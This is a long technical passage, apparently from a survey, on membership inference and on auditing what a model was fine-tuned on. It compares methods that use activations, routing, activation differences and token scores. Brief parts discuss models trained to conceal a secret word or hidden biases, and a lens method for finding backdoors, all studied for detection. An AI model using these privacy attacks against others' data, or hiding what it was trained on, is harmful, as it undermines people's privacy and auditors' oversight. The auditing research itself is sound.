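| None | None | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| None | Softmax layer | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| None | Last block | 53.1% | 51.7% |
| Mirroring, small crops | None | 77.4% | 79.5% |
| Mirroring, small crops | Softmax layer | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Mirroring, small crops | Last block | 53.1% | 52.2% |
| Mirroring, full crops | None | 68.0% | 64.3% |
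| Mirroring, full crops | Softmax layer | 60.8% | 58.5% |
| Mirroring, full crops | Last block | 52.9% | 53.2% |

Without augmentation, the attack kept more than half of its advantage over guessing after the softmax layer was removed. The penultimate activations therefore carried a substantial membership signal, which a classifier trained on other images could detect. The attack lost almost all of its advantage when the attacker also had to replace the last block, which is the final stage of ResNet-101 or the fully connected layers of VGG-16. The fully connected layers contain most of VGG-16's weights, so removing them also removes much of the network's capacity to memorise.

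Most of the readable signal is therefore near the output, as neural collapse would suggest. The lower layers may still contain signal that the attack misses, because the attacker sees them only through a new block trained on public data, which may discard details that a direct comparison of activations would find.

Augmentation weakened the signal because the network rarely trained on the same version of an image twice. With full crops, an attack on the penultimate activations was right about 60% of the time. At that accuracy, the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by only 20 percentage points. For example, the attack might flag 50% of the members and 30% of the non-members. That evidence would be too weak for a hospital to accuse a company of training on a particular scan.

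Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried comparing the penultimate activations directly. They trained 20 shadow models on the public images, each with a different subset held out, and used regression to translate each shadow model's activations into the target model's. A classifier trained on the translated activations was right 60.6% of the time for ResNet-101 and 73.8% for VGG-16 without augmentation. Retraining the softmax layer, a simpler method, did better on both networks, by a wide margin on ResNet-101. Translation errors are a likely reason, since neurons in separately trained networks do not correspond to one another.

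### Which layers reveal the most?

Nasr and colleagues compared layers by attacking each one separately in an AlexNet that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-100. The attacker already knew 25,000 of the 50,000 training images and 5,000 images not used in training, and trained a classifier on the target's own activations to distinguish the two groups. Because the attack used no shadow models, the order of the neurons was not a problem. The table gives the accuracy on 5,000 other members and 5,000 other non-members, along with results for attacks that used the gradients of the loss with respect to each layer's weights.

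| Layer | Layer's output | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last (class probabilities) | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Second to last | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| Third to last | 72.9% | 73.5% |
| Combined | 74.6% (three layers) | 75.15% (four layers) |

Later layers leaked slightly more than earlier ones, which Nasr and colleagues attribute to late layers being more specific. Combining the later layers added almost nothing. The penultimate activations did no better than the class probabilities, although they contain at least as much information for an attacker who has the final-layer weights.

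Gradients made a much greater difference on DenseNet, a larger and more accurate network. An attack using only its outputs was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 74.3% for an attack with full access. Training pushes the gradients for training examples towards zero, and in a network with millions of weights this can distinguish them from other examples even when the predictions barely differ. The AlexNet result fits the theorem that outputs can suffice, but the DenseNet result supports Suri and colleagues' objection that the theorem does not cover ordinary training.

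The members came from CIFAR-100's official training set and the non-members from its official test set, rather than from a fresh random split. A difference between those sets could explain some of the attack's success, though it would not obviously favour one layer over another.

Two later studies also found that later layers leak more. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) repeated the attack with access to only some layers and found that a combination of layers leaked little more than the last of them alone. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) used a separate classifier for each layer, and accuracy increased with depth.

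Some evidence points to the middle layers instead. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) starts with an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations as the candidate image in a chosen group of layers. It then runs an existing gradient-based membership test on the artificial image. On a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUC from 0.534 to 0.811 and the TPR at 1% FPR from 0.9% to 11.8%.

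Matching early layers gave weak results on this transformer. Late layers were the most reliable, but on CIFAR-100 the middle layers sometimes gave the strongest results, depending on the settings. Matching all layers at once was no better than matching the best group. These findings qualify the ordering that Nasr and colleagues reported but don't reverse it. They concern the layers used to build an artificial image, not the membership signal in each layer's activations.

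The technique also failed to help on some networks. On ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC fell from 0.584 to 0.530. How the experiment split the data is not entirely clear. Kravchik Taub and colleagues trained each network on half of CIFAR's training images and describe the other half as non-members, but they say the non-members in the final test came from CIFAR's original test set.

Their comparison includes a shadow-model attack on the penultimate layer. The attack uses the layer's activations, the gradients of the loss with respect to them, and each activation's contribution to the correct class's score. Its AUC ranged from 0.495 to 0.620 over four networks and two datasets, which is a poor result. However, the description of the attack doesn't mention matching neurons between the shadow models and the target, and Cretu and colleagues found that misaligned neurons can hide a real signal.

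The choice of neurons within a layer may matter too. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, used five statistical methods to rank neurons by how differently they responded to members and non-members. In a two-dimensional plot of a face network's penultimate activations, members and non-members overlapped less when the plot included only the top 20% of neurons. If only a few neurons carry the membership signal, the hundreds of others could obscure it. However, the method ranks neurons in a shadow model, and the same neurons may not matter in the target model.

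### NART: reading every layer of a language model

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Was My Data Used for Training?*, report far stronger results for language models. Their method, Neural Activations Reveal Training (NART), uses activations from all layers. They built three collections of 6,000 texts each from Wikipedia pages (WikiTection), news articles (NewsTection) and scientific papers (ArXivTection) published after the models' training had ended. They then fine-tuned models on a random selection from each collection, usually for three passes, and used the selected texts as members and the rest as non-members.

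From each collection they took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and used three quarters to train the membership classifier and one quarter to test it. The method has five steps:

1. Cut each text into pieces of 128 tokens and put each piece into a prompt that gives its topic and asks the model to continue or analyse it.
2. Record the activations at the last token in every layer. For GPT2-xl, this gives 48 layers of 6,400 numbers, or 307,200 in all.
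3. Normalise each activation by subtracting its mean over all texts and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Either keep all the numbers or summarise each layer. One summary uses the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and 50 percentiles, and another uses a histogram with 200 bins.
5. Pass the result through a triplet network, which converts it to a shorter vector, and give the piece the label of the nearest of 100 labelled examples. The text counts as a member if at least half of its pieces do.

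The triplet network learns from groups of three pieces: an anchor, a positive example with the same membership label, and a negative example with the other label. Its loss is

max(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + 1, 0),

where d is the distance between two of the shorter vectors. If the distances are 0.5 and 1.2, the loss is 0.3. Training reduces it by pulling the matching pair together and pushing the other pair apart, until the second distance exceeds the first by at least 1.

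GPT2-xl passes only 1,600 values from one layer to the next, so the 6,400 values must come from neurons inside each layer. NART's last layer is therefore close, but not identical, to the penultimate representation.

Across seven models, three collections and three ways of preparing the activations, the AUC ranged from 0.965 to 0.999. On WikiTection and ArXivTection, the TPR at 1% FPR was between 93% and 99% for the three models tested at that level. In a comparison on four models, a loss-based test had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.53, and linear probes on the best single layer reached 0.72 to 0.84. Logistic regression on NART's features reached about 0.95 on ArXivTection with only 200 training examples, so the triplet network accounts for only part of the improvement.

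The comparison does not include output-based tests that use the base model as a reference. These tests measure how much fine-tuning improved the model's predictions for a particular text, which removes much of the difference between easy and hard texts. Without them, the results do not show that NART's activations reveal more than the outputs could.

### What NART may be detecting

The split appears clean. Tan, Luan and colleagues ran three blind baselines on each collection, using dates, word counts and rare words. The baselines' AUCs ranged from 0.489 to 0.526, so members and non-members did not obviously differ in wording or date.

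The results for single layers are harder to explain. The table gives the AUC when NART used only one of the 32 layers in LLaMA3-8B.

| Layer used | ArXivTection | WikiTection | NewsTection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.507 |
| 7 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.779 |
| 18 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.569 |
| 25 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| 32 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

On WikiTection, layer 1 activations separated members from non-members almost perfectly, even though that layer has done little more than combine the tokens once. If the traces of training were mainly in the late layers, layer 1 should have separated them poorly. The same model's loss had an AUC of only 0.521. It is hard to see how fine-tuning could make nearly every training text identifiable from the first layer while barely improving the model's predictions for those texts.

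On NewsTection, the AUC was high at layer 7, fell almost to chance at layer 18 and rose again at layer 25. Any information about the text that reaches layer 25 must pass through layer 18 in some form, so the dip may reflect the classifier more than the model. Tan, Luan and colleagues attribute the dip to unstable low-level features in the early and middle layers and to the complexity of news text. Their explanation could account for why layer 1 failed on news, but not for why it succeeded elsewhere.

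The size of the training set also had surprisingly little effect. With larger collections and fine-tuning on 100,000 texts, the AUC was still between 0.951 and 0.999. Individual examples usually become harder to detect as the training set grows, because each has less influence on the weights.

Two samples from the same article with the same membership label could produce a false signal of this kind, because the classifier could recognise the article from layer 1 alone. Tan, Luan and colleagues divided the texts into training and test sets before cutting them into pieces, so no sample had pieces in both sets. They do not say whether two samples can come from the same article. This matters most for ArXivTection, where each sample has 2,048 tokens and a full paper is usually much longer. However, shared articles should also have helped a classifier based on word counts, which scored no better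 than guessing.

The most useful experiment that Tan, Luan and colleagues do not report is running NART on the same texts with the original model, before fine-tuning. An AUC near 0.5 would show that the difference came from training, while a high AUC would mean that the texts, or the way the researchers prepared them, already differed.

They did test whether the classifier works on a source it has not trained on. They trained it on two collections and tested it on the third, with these AUCs:

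| Classifier trained on | Tested on | GPT2-xl | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and scientific papers | Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Wikipedia and news | Scientific papers | 0.918 | 0.751 | 0.970 |
| Wikipedia and scientific papers | News | 0.712 | 0.889 | 0.762 |

The Wikipedia results suggest that at least part of the signal is common to different kinds of text. For news, however, the TPR at 5% FPR fell to about 21% on two of the three models. An auditor whose labelled examples were all scientific papers could not rely on the classifier to identify which news articles were in the training set.

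Even within one source, the auditor needs some texts that the model definitely trained on. Fifty labelled examples were enough in these experiments, but when 20% of the labels were wrong, the AUC fell to between 0.768 and 0.946. Tan, Luan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could treat texts published before training as members and later ones as non-members. They reject this method for evaluating membership tests, because older and newer texts can differ in ways unrelated to training. A classifier trained on such labels could learn those differences instead of membership.

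### NART on pretrained models

A fine-tuned model is trained on a small collection several times, whereas a pretrained model is usually trained on each text about once, among billions of others. Tan, Luan and colleagues therefore also tested two pretrained models whose training data is public. They took 1,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts from each of three datasets: the Pile, which combines text from 22 sources; MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile; and DCLM, a collection of web text. The ranges in the table cover the three ways of preparing the activations.

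| Model and dataset | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, Pile | 0.918–0.931 | 65–69% | 19–20% |
| Pythia-12B, MIMIR | 0.932–0.967 | 53–83% | 30–36% |
| DCLM-1B, DCLM | 0.935–0.988 | 73–98% | 15–44% |

The AUCs are still high, but the test misses most members at a 1% false-alarm rate. The TPR of about 20% on the Pile is the same as in the earlier example of a hospital checking 100,000 scans, where most flags were false. The figures at 1% are also imprecise. If these experiments used NART's usual division, each test set had about 250 non-members, so the threshold allowed only two false alarms.

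Tan, Luan and colleagues think the detection rates are lower because the model memorises texts less when it processes them only once. But they report blind baselines only for their own three collections. Any difference in source or preparation between the training and test texts would raise the pretrained scores, so these results are weaker evidence of membership than the fine-tuned ones, even apart from their lower detection rates.

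### Other internal signals

Some methods change the model slightly and observe the response. Nasr and colleagues tried this in collaborative training, which could, for example, let several hospitals build one model without sharing scans. A dishonest participant adjusts the shared model to increase its loss on a particular scan. If another participant has that scan, that participant's next round of training sharply reduces the gradient of the loss on it. On DenseNet, this raised the dishonest participant's accuracy at identifying training examples from 72.2% to 76.7%.

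*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, 2026) applies a similar idea to a finished language model. The tester makes one small change to the weights that increases the loss on the candidate text, then measures how far the hidden activations and outputs move. They moved less for memorised texts than for unused ones. The datasets derive from existing membership benchmarks, so the results depend on how non-members were chosen for those benchmarks. *AttenMIA* (2026) tests for membership using attention patterns, which describe how strongly the model links each token to earlier ones.

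*When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests an internal signal with more careful controls. It studies mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router multiplies the token's hidden representation by a matrix of weights and applies softmax to the result. Its choices therefore reveal part of that representation, and companies may record them to monitor the load on each expert.

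The researchers shuffled collections of scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia articles. From each collection they formed four groups of members and non-members, with no document in more than one group, and fine-tuned a copy of the same base model on each group's members. They treated each copy in turn as the target and trained a membership classifier on the other three. Since all the copies started from the same weights, their experts stayed in the same order. Four blind text classifiers had AUCs of 0.482 to 0.533 across all the groups.

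The classifier used a large set of output measurements, either alone or with each expert's average routing probability. The output measurements included comparisons with the base model, which NART's comparison lacks. After one pass of fine-tuning, the output measurements alone gave a TPR of 67% to 94% at 1% FPR. Adding the routing probabilities raised the TPR by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and collection. The gain remained when the classifier received only the router's choice of experts, without their probabilities.

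Tan, Liu and colleagues also ran the control that NART lacks. On one model fine-tuned on scientific papers, they tested the part of the hidden representations visible to the router and a random projection of the same size. The table shows the approximate changes in membership AUC.

| Passes of fine-tuning | Part visible to the router | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.515 |
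| 2 | 0.661 | 0.594 |

The signal was absent before fine-tuning and grew with repetition, as expected if training caused it. Freezing the router's weights during fine-tuning made no difference to its AUC after two passes, so the signal did not depend on the router memorising anything. It reflected changes in the hidden representations.

These AUCs are far below NART's, even though both experiments used fine-tuned models and random splits. The two methods measure different things, and NART has access to many more activations, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, an AUC of 0.522 after one pass makes it more surprising that NART could identify nearly every member from a single early layer after three passes.

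In the same model and collection, adding routing to the output measurements raised the TPR at 1% FPR by 8.4 percentage points, even though routing alone had an AUC of only 0.522. Part of the gain may come from information about the text, such as its subject or difficulty, which would help the classifier judge whether the model's loss is unusually low for that kind of text. The base model's routing also contains this information but isn't affected by the fine-tuning data. Using it instead of the target's routing would show how much of the gain depends on membership information in the activations.

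## Comparing models on the same neutral inputs: what was this model fine-tuned on?

Suppose a company sells a hospital a language model for drafting letters to patients and won't say how it trained the model. The hospital has no particular dataset in mind, so it can't use the tests that need a candidate dataset. But if the company fine-tuned a public base model, an investigator can give both models the same unrelated text, such as random web pages, and compare their activations. The input is identical, so any difference comes from the fine-tuning.

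The fine-tuned model started from the base model's weights, so the two models' neurons mostly correspond. The activation difference is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's activation on the same input.

### From activation differences to words

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, passed 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both models. They recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens and averaged the difference between the models at each position.

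Averaging removes changes that depend on the text and keeps those that are always present. Suppose the layer produces two numbers, and fine-tuning changes them from (1, 2) to (1.5, 4) on one text and from (3, 0) to (2.5, 2) on another. The differences are (0.5, 2) and (−0.5, 2), which average to (0, 2). The changes to the first number cancel, while the increase in the second remains because it occurs on both texts.

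Minder and colleagues interpreted the average difference in three ways:

- The logit lens treats the difference as if it were a last-layer activation and multiplies it by the model's final weights. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the difference promotes.
- Patchscope uses a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The researchers insert a scaled copy of the difference at the last token, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that matches it.
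- Steering adds a scaled copy of the difference to every token's activation while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning.

For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered the same model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it gave tips on high-growth shares.

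The comparison covered 33 fine-tuned models built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six on a guessing game in which they had to conceal a secret word. The last was trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats.

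At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. Picking the best position requires knowing what the model was fine-tuned on, so these figures overstate how well the method works.

In a second experiment, closer to a real investigation, an agent based on GPT-5 received the interpreted differences and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other agents could only chat with the two models. A grader that knew the answer scored each description from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had found the broad topic.

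| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agents did well on the guessing-game models, which openly explain the game in chat. On the other models, activation differences gave the agent a large advantage, even when it could not send any prompts.

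The method can reveal what a model learned without revealing its training data, as the cat-loving model shows. Patchscope produced "cat" and "kitty", and the agent got full marks for saying that the model favoured cats, but the training data consisted entirely of numbers. Usually, though, what a model learned is a good guide to its training data.

### Independent tests of the method

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reran the comparison on three of the models trained on harmful advice. The agent with activation differences averaged 3.55 out of 5 without sending any prompts, while the chat-only agent averaged 1.80 after sending five.

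They also tried putting the differences into words with a natural language autoencoder, which has two parts. One describes an activation in a few sentences, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. On the harmful-advice models, the autoencoder scored 2.67, better than chatting but worse than the original method. Its descriptions tended to open with remarks about genre and format, such as a "blog-style" tone, and the agent mistook these for the main finding.

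The autoencoders did better on models trained to conceal a secret word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested 20 such models for each of four base models and recovered most of the words. The most informative tokens usually came before the user's question, in the fixed text that opens every conversation. A language model's activation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the investigator's choice of question could not have affected the activations at these opening tokens.

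A control showed that some apparent successes were false. The autoencoders often produced "book", and less often "song", regardless of a model's secret word, so they appeared to succeed on the models whose secret words were "book" and "song". An investigator who reads words from activation differences needs to know which words the method tends to produce regardless of the model.

### Overfitting to uniform data

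A model fine-tuned on cake recipes represents baking even when it processes a random web page. Minder and colleagues suggest that this is a result of overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time, because doing so is never a mistake on the training data.

To test this, they removed the constant shift while the fine-tuned model was running. They replaced the part of its activation along the average difference with the corresponding part of the base model's activation. In the example above, the average difference is entirely in the second number, so (1.5, 4) becomes (1.5, 2).

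This increased the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models, so the shift had been lowering it. On ordinary text, it reduced the loss for Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama model, as the overfitting explanation predicts. For Gemma3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect, so that result is inconclusive.

If uniform data causes the shift, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues added up to 80,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 containing false facts. Adding 4,000 made the trace much harder to read. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. The models still learned the false facts to varying degrees, although Llama 3.2 1B learned them less well as the trace faded.

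Ordinary chat training uses varied data and left little or no detectable trace, but the agent could still identify narrow training that followed it. When the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original model that preceded chat training, the agent did about as well as before, even though the difference now included the effects of both stages. An investigator therefore has a good chance of recognising a model whose final training used only medical letters, but a much lower chance if the company mixed those letters with general text.

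Mixing general data into the fine-tuning set may hide the topic without removing the shift in activations. *The Illusion of Expertise* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take both images and text. When general examples made up half of a biomedical model's fine-tuning data, the largest average difference, relative to the size of the activations, fell only from 0.471 to 0.446. This does not directly contradict the result from Minder and colleagues, who used different kinds of model and data and measured how well the difference revealed the topic rather than how large it was. A large difference might no longer point clearly to biomedicine if general data caused part of it.

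### Grouping models by their final-layer activations

In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) used activation differences at the final layer, which would be called the penultimate layer in a classifier. They treated each difference as a model's position on a map rather than turning it into words. They wrote five generic prompts, each an instruction template with no real instruction in it, and averaged the differences at the last token across the prompts.

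The researchers fine-tuned 15 models from each of three base models, with three each trained on law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and coding. They used the silhouette score to measure how well the models grouped by domain. If a model's average distance is 2 to others in its own domain and 5 to those in the nearest other domain, its score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means that the model is closer to another group than to its own.

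| What represents each model | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Final-layer activation differences | 0.61 |
| Differences in next-token scores | 0.51 |
| Which weights changed most | 0.19 |
| Meaning of the generated text | 0.09 |
| All the weights added in fine-tuning | −0.04 |

The groups persisted when the number of examples and the length of training changed, but the score fell to 0.38 when the learning rate varied within each domain.

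Mixed training data could mislead an investigator who relies on this map. The differences are roughly additive. A model fine-tuned on both mathematics and code had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the sum of the two separate differences, but 0.70 with mathematics alone and only 0.27 with code alone. An investigator looking for the nearest group would probably recognise the mathematics and could easily miss the code.

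The main weakness is that each domain had only one dataset. The three medical models trained on different examples, but all the examples came from PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research papers. The models may have grouped together because of the dataset's subject or because of its format, such as a question followed by a short verdict. Researchers need several datasets per domain to separate these two explanations.

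### Holding out whole datasets

Rane (2026) ran that test on a small scale in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B on 18 public datasets, twice each, producing 36 models. The datasets covered medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing, with three or four per domain. He used LoRA, which reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the base weights and training a small set of additional ones.

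Each model then answered 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe its morning routine. Rane trained three simple linear classifiers to identify the domain, using different information:

- Activations, summarised in 78 numbers that describe how large and how variable they are at each depth.
- Outputs, summarised in 455 numbers that cover the length, vocabulary and meaning of the answers and how certain the model was of each token.
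- Weights, summarised in 48 numbers that describe the size and shape of the changes from fine-tuning.

To test a dataset, he removed both models trained on it from the classifier's training data. The classifier then had to recognise a medical model using what it had learned from models trained on other medical datasets. He fixed the datasets, prompts and scoring before training any of the models.

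| Information used | Correct domain, dataset held out | 95% interval, resampling models | 95% interval, resampling datasets | Correct dataset, when known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 61.1% | 44.4–77.8% | 41.7–80.6% | 100% |
| Outputs | 63.9% | 49.9–77.8% | 41.7–86.1% | 94.4% |
| Weights | 41.7% | 25.0–58.3% | 19.4–63.9% | 100% |
| Guessing | 20% | | | 5.6% |

Both activations and outputs beat guessing, but the intervals are wide. The two models trained on each dataset are not independent, so resampling whole datasets gives the more reliable interval. By that interval, the weights result could be due to chance. Activations and outputs differ by only one model, with 22 correct out of 36 against 23.

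The last column of the table is for an easier task, in which the classifier had already trained on one of the two models from each dataset and had to match the other to it. Activations and weights both gave 100% accuracy. In an early trial, Rane got 100% accuracy on domains by holding out individual models instead of whole datasets, but a control with shuffled labels showed that the classifier had only recognised the datasets. The same could have happened in any experiment with one dataset per domain.

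For each dataset, Rane then trained a third model on a new random sample. Most of the new samples overlapped little with the old ones, but the classifiers still matched models to datasets 98% to 100% of the time. So the fingerprint, like idSCD's descriptor, mostly reflects the kind of text in a dataset rather than the particular examples.

The activation classifier mislabelled four of the eight medical models as creative writing and three of the eight creative models as medical. Both domains consist mostly of English prose. The output classifier avoided most of those errors but confused code with mathematics, so combining activations and outputs might work better than either alone. Rane did not report a combined classifier.

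His activation features also record the size of activations but not their direction, and they do not subtract the base model's activations. Xu and colleagues kept the whole difference vector. Nobody has yet shown how well that vector identifies the domain of a held-out dataset, so 61% may not be the limit for activations.

### Recognisable patterns without recognisable words

An activation difference can identify a domain even if no one can describe the difference in words. Zeng and colleagues compared base models with versions fine-tuned for biomedicine, food and satellite images. The average difference was 0.265 with the correct images, 0.285 with blank images and 0.282 with random noise, so it depended little on what the images showed.

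They then tried to identify the domain from each of 12 of these differences, which covered three domains with four random seeds each. They held out one seed at a time, averaged each domain's differences over the other three seeds, and assigned each held-out difference to the domain with the nearest average. All 12 assignments were correct. They got none right when they used the tokens that each difference promoted most, and 58% right when they combined the two methods.

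The perfect score is less impressive because the method had labelled examples from all three domains and only had to choose between them. This is closer to Rane's task of recognising known datasets than to describing an unknown one. If the seeds were repeated measurements of the same three models and not separate training runs, the task was even easier.

The failure of the promoted words matters more when an investigator has no examples to compare. Minder and colleagues got good results with words, and found Patchscope more informative than the logit lens, but their models had trained on very uniform text. For a model like those in Zeng and colleagues' study, an investigator might have to fine-tune reference models on several likely domains and see which one the unknown model resembles. Xu and colleagues tried a small-scale version of this, fine-tuning a base model on 20 new examples from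 a domain. The resulting model was nearest to the correct group of models in 13 of 15 cases, though the examples came from the same datasets those models had trained on.

Zeng and colleagues also found evidence that the shift affects behaviour. Biomedical fine-tuning had reduced one model's accuracy on a general test of image understanding from 55.0% to 34.7%. Subtracting 60% of the average difference at eight layers raised accuracy to 45.7%, while subtracting the average difference for the other two domains lowered it.

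### Do investigators need activations?

A model's outputs may be enough to tell what it was fine-tuned on. The chest-scan network has fewer scores than activations, but a language model has far more scores than activations. Xu and colleagues' models turn about 4,000 activations into more than 100,000 token scores, so different final-layer activations normally produce different scores. An investigator with all the scores and the final weights could in principle recover the activations. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, next-token scores had a lower silhouette score than activations (0.51 against 0.61), probably because distances between scores differ from distances between activations, not because the scores lack information.

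Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) showed in *Diff Mining* that next-token scores can work better than activation differences. They gave both models the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts. At each position they listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most after fine-tuning, and counted which tokens appeared on these lists most often. A token whose score rises slightly in thousands of contexts will stand out in the count, even if the model would never choose it in a normal answer.

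They compared this with activation differences on models trained on false facts about baking, diluted with up to twice as much ordinary text. Their method found more relevant tokens at every level of dilution, and an agent that used those tokens described the fine-tuning more accurately. How well ordinary data hides the topic therefore depends on the method. However, the comparison covered only one family of models and used the logit lens instead of the stronger Patchscope.

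Kocher and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to have 52 hidden biases, including a tendency to add chocolate to recipes. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), and were related to at least a third of the biases. But the researchers used the known list of biases to match them to tokens. An investigator without that list would have to infer from tokens near the top, such as "aluminum" and "atomic", that the model tends to quote the atomic numbers of elements.

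Many companies provide only text, without token scores. When Rane repeated his output test without the features that need those scores, accuracy stayed at 63.9%. It was 61.1% when he used only the average meaning of the answers. Xu and colleagues had found that the same kind of representation hardly grouped their models. Rane's explanation is that the text does reflect the domain, but answers differ more in other ways, so a classifier trained to detect the domain can find it when simple distances can't. He also used 200 prompts, while Xu and colleagues used five.

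Generated text can reveal something about pretraining, even though there is no earlier model to subtract. Mansour and Heckel, who matched generated text to web collections with 89% accuracy, also estimated the mixture of sources used to train two models with 1.3 billion parameters. They generated 2,048 passages from each model, starting each with a single random token, and counted how many a classifier assigned to each source. The estimates were close to the true proportions for most sources. One model had not trained on scientific papers from arXiv or on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the classifier assigned almost no passages to either. But it wrongly assigned some to C4, a web collection that overlaps with one the model had used.

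This method still needs samples of every likely source to train the classifier, so it can only choose among those sources. If two datasets contain the same sources in different proportions, single passages may not show which dataset a model was fine-tuned on.

Similar outputs can also suggest where fine-tuning data came from. When Mansour and Heckel gave seven chat models the same set of prompts, their usual classifier could not tell DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's (a 48.7% error rate), though it separated the two models much more easily on other sets of prompts. One possible explanation is that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's answers to the first set. To test whether training on GPT-4o's answers could make a model this hard to distinguish from it, they fine-tuned another model on 30,000 of them. A stronger classifier's accuracy at telling that model from GPT-4o fell from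 97.4% to 79.8%. The evidence about DeepSeek remains circumstantial, because the two models could have similar styles for other reasons.

White-box access is therefore most useful when the fine-tuning data was narrow and the investigator has no list of likely domains. Activation differences can then suggest a topic that the investigator would probably miss in ordinary conversation with the model.

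### Which layer and which token?

Xu and colleagues compared layers directly and found silhouette scores of 0.51 a third of the way through the model, 0.61 halfway, 0.64 at two thirds and 0.61 at the last layer. The penultimate representation is a reasonable choice by this measure, but the middle layer did just as well. Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations. Zeng and colleagues found the largest differences in late layers, though larger differences are not necessarily easier to interpret.

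The logit lens has a particular problem at earlier layers because it treats a direction there as if it meant the same as it would at the end of the model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that looks for hidden backdoors by applying the lens at every layer. A further variant accounts for the rest of the model by first multiplying the activation difference by a matrix that estimates how a shift at that layer would change the final activation.

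In Xu and colleagues' tests, the choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. The score was 0.22 for the first token of the prompt, 0.39 for a middle one and 0.61 for the last, where the model is about to begin its answer. Minder and colleagues found the opposite on web text, where later tokens generally revealed less. The inputs may explain the disagreement, since web text has its own subject matter for the model to represent, while Xu and colleagues' prompts have almost none.

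Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that prompts about the suspected topic shifted activations roughly three to five times as much as neutral prompts did, but larger shifts do not necessarily make models easier to tell apart. When Xu and colleagues used prompts from particular domains, the silhouette score fell from 0.61 to 0.42. One possible reason is that a medical question produces medicine-related activations in every model, including those fine-tuned on law or code.

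## Tests on released models: when a difference in data looks like membership

Researchers can use random splits to check whether a test detects individual training examples, but only when they know which examples the model trained on. Many developers of released models don't disclose their training data, so researchers testing these models have to guess which texts are members.

Researchers usually guess membership from dates. They label text that was online well before a model's release as member text, and text that appeared after the release as non-member text. WikiMIA, a benchmark used in many of these studies, takes members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. For a model trained between those dates, the non-member labels are correct and the member labels very likely are too. But the two groups also differ in subject,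 because only the newer pages can mention the storms and elections of 2023. A test that gives older pages higher scores will therefore have a high AUC on WikiMIA, even if it can't detect whether the model was trained on them.

### Guessing membership without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured the size of this problem on eight published benchmarks using three simple blind baselines. One labels a text as a member if all the dates in it fall before a cutoff. Another learns from word counts. The third finds words and short phrases that are common in members and rare in non-members, then labels any text that contains one as a member. The table compares the best blind result on each benchmark with the best published membership test.

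| Benchmark | Measure | Best membership test | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
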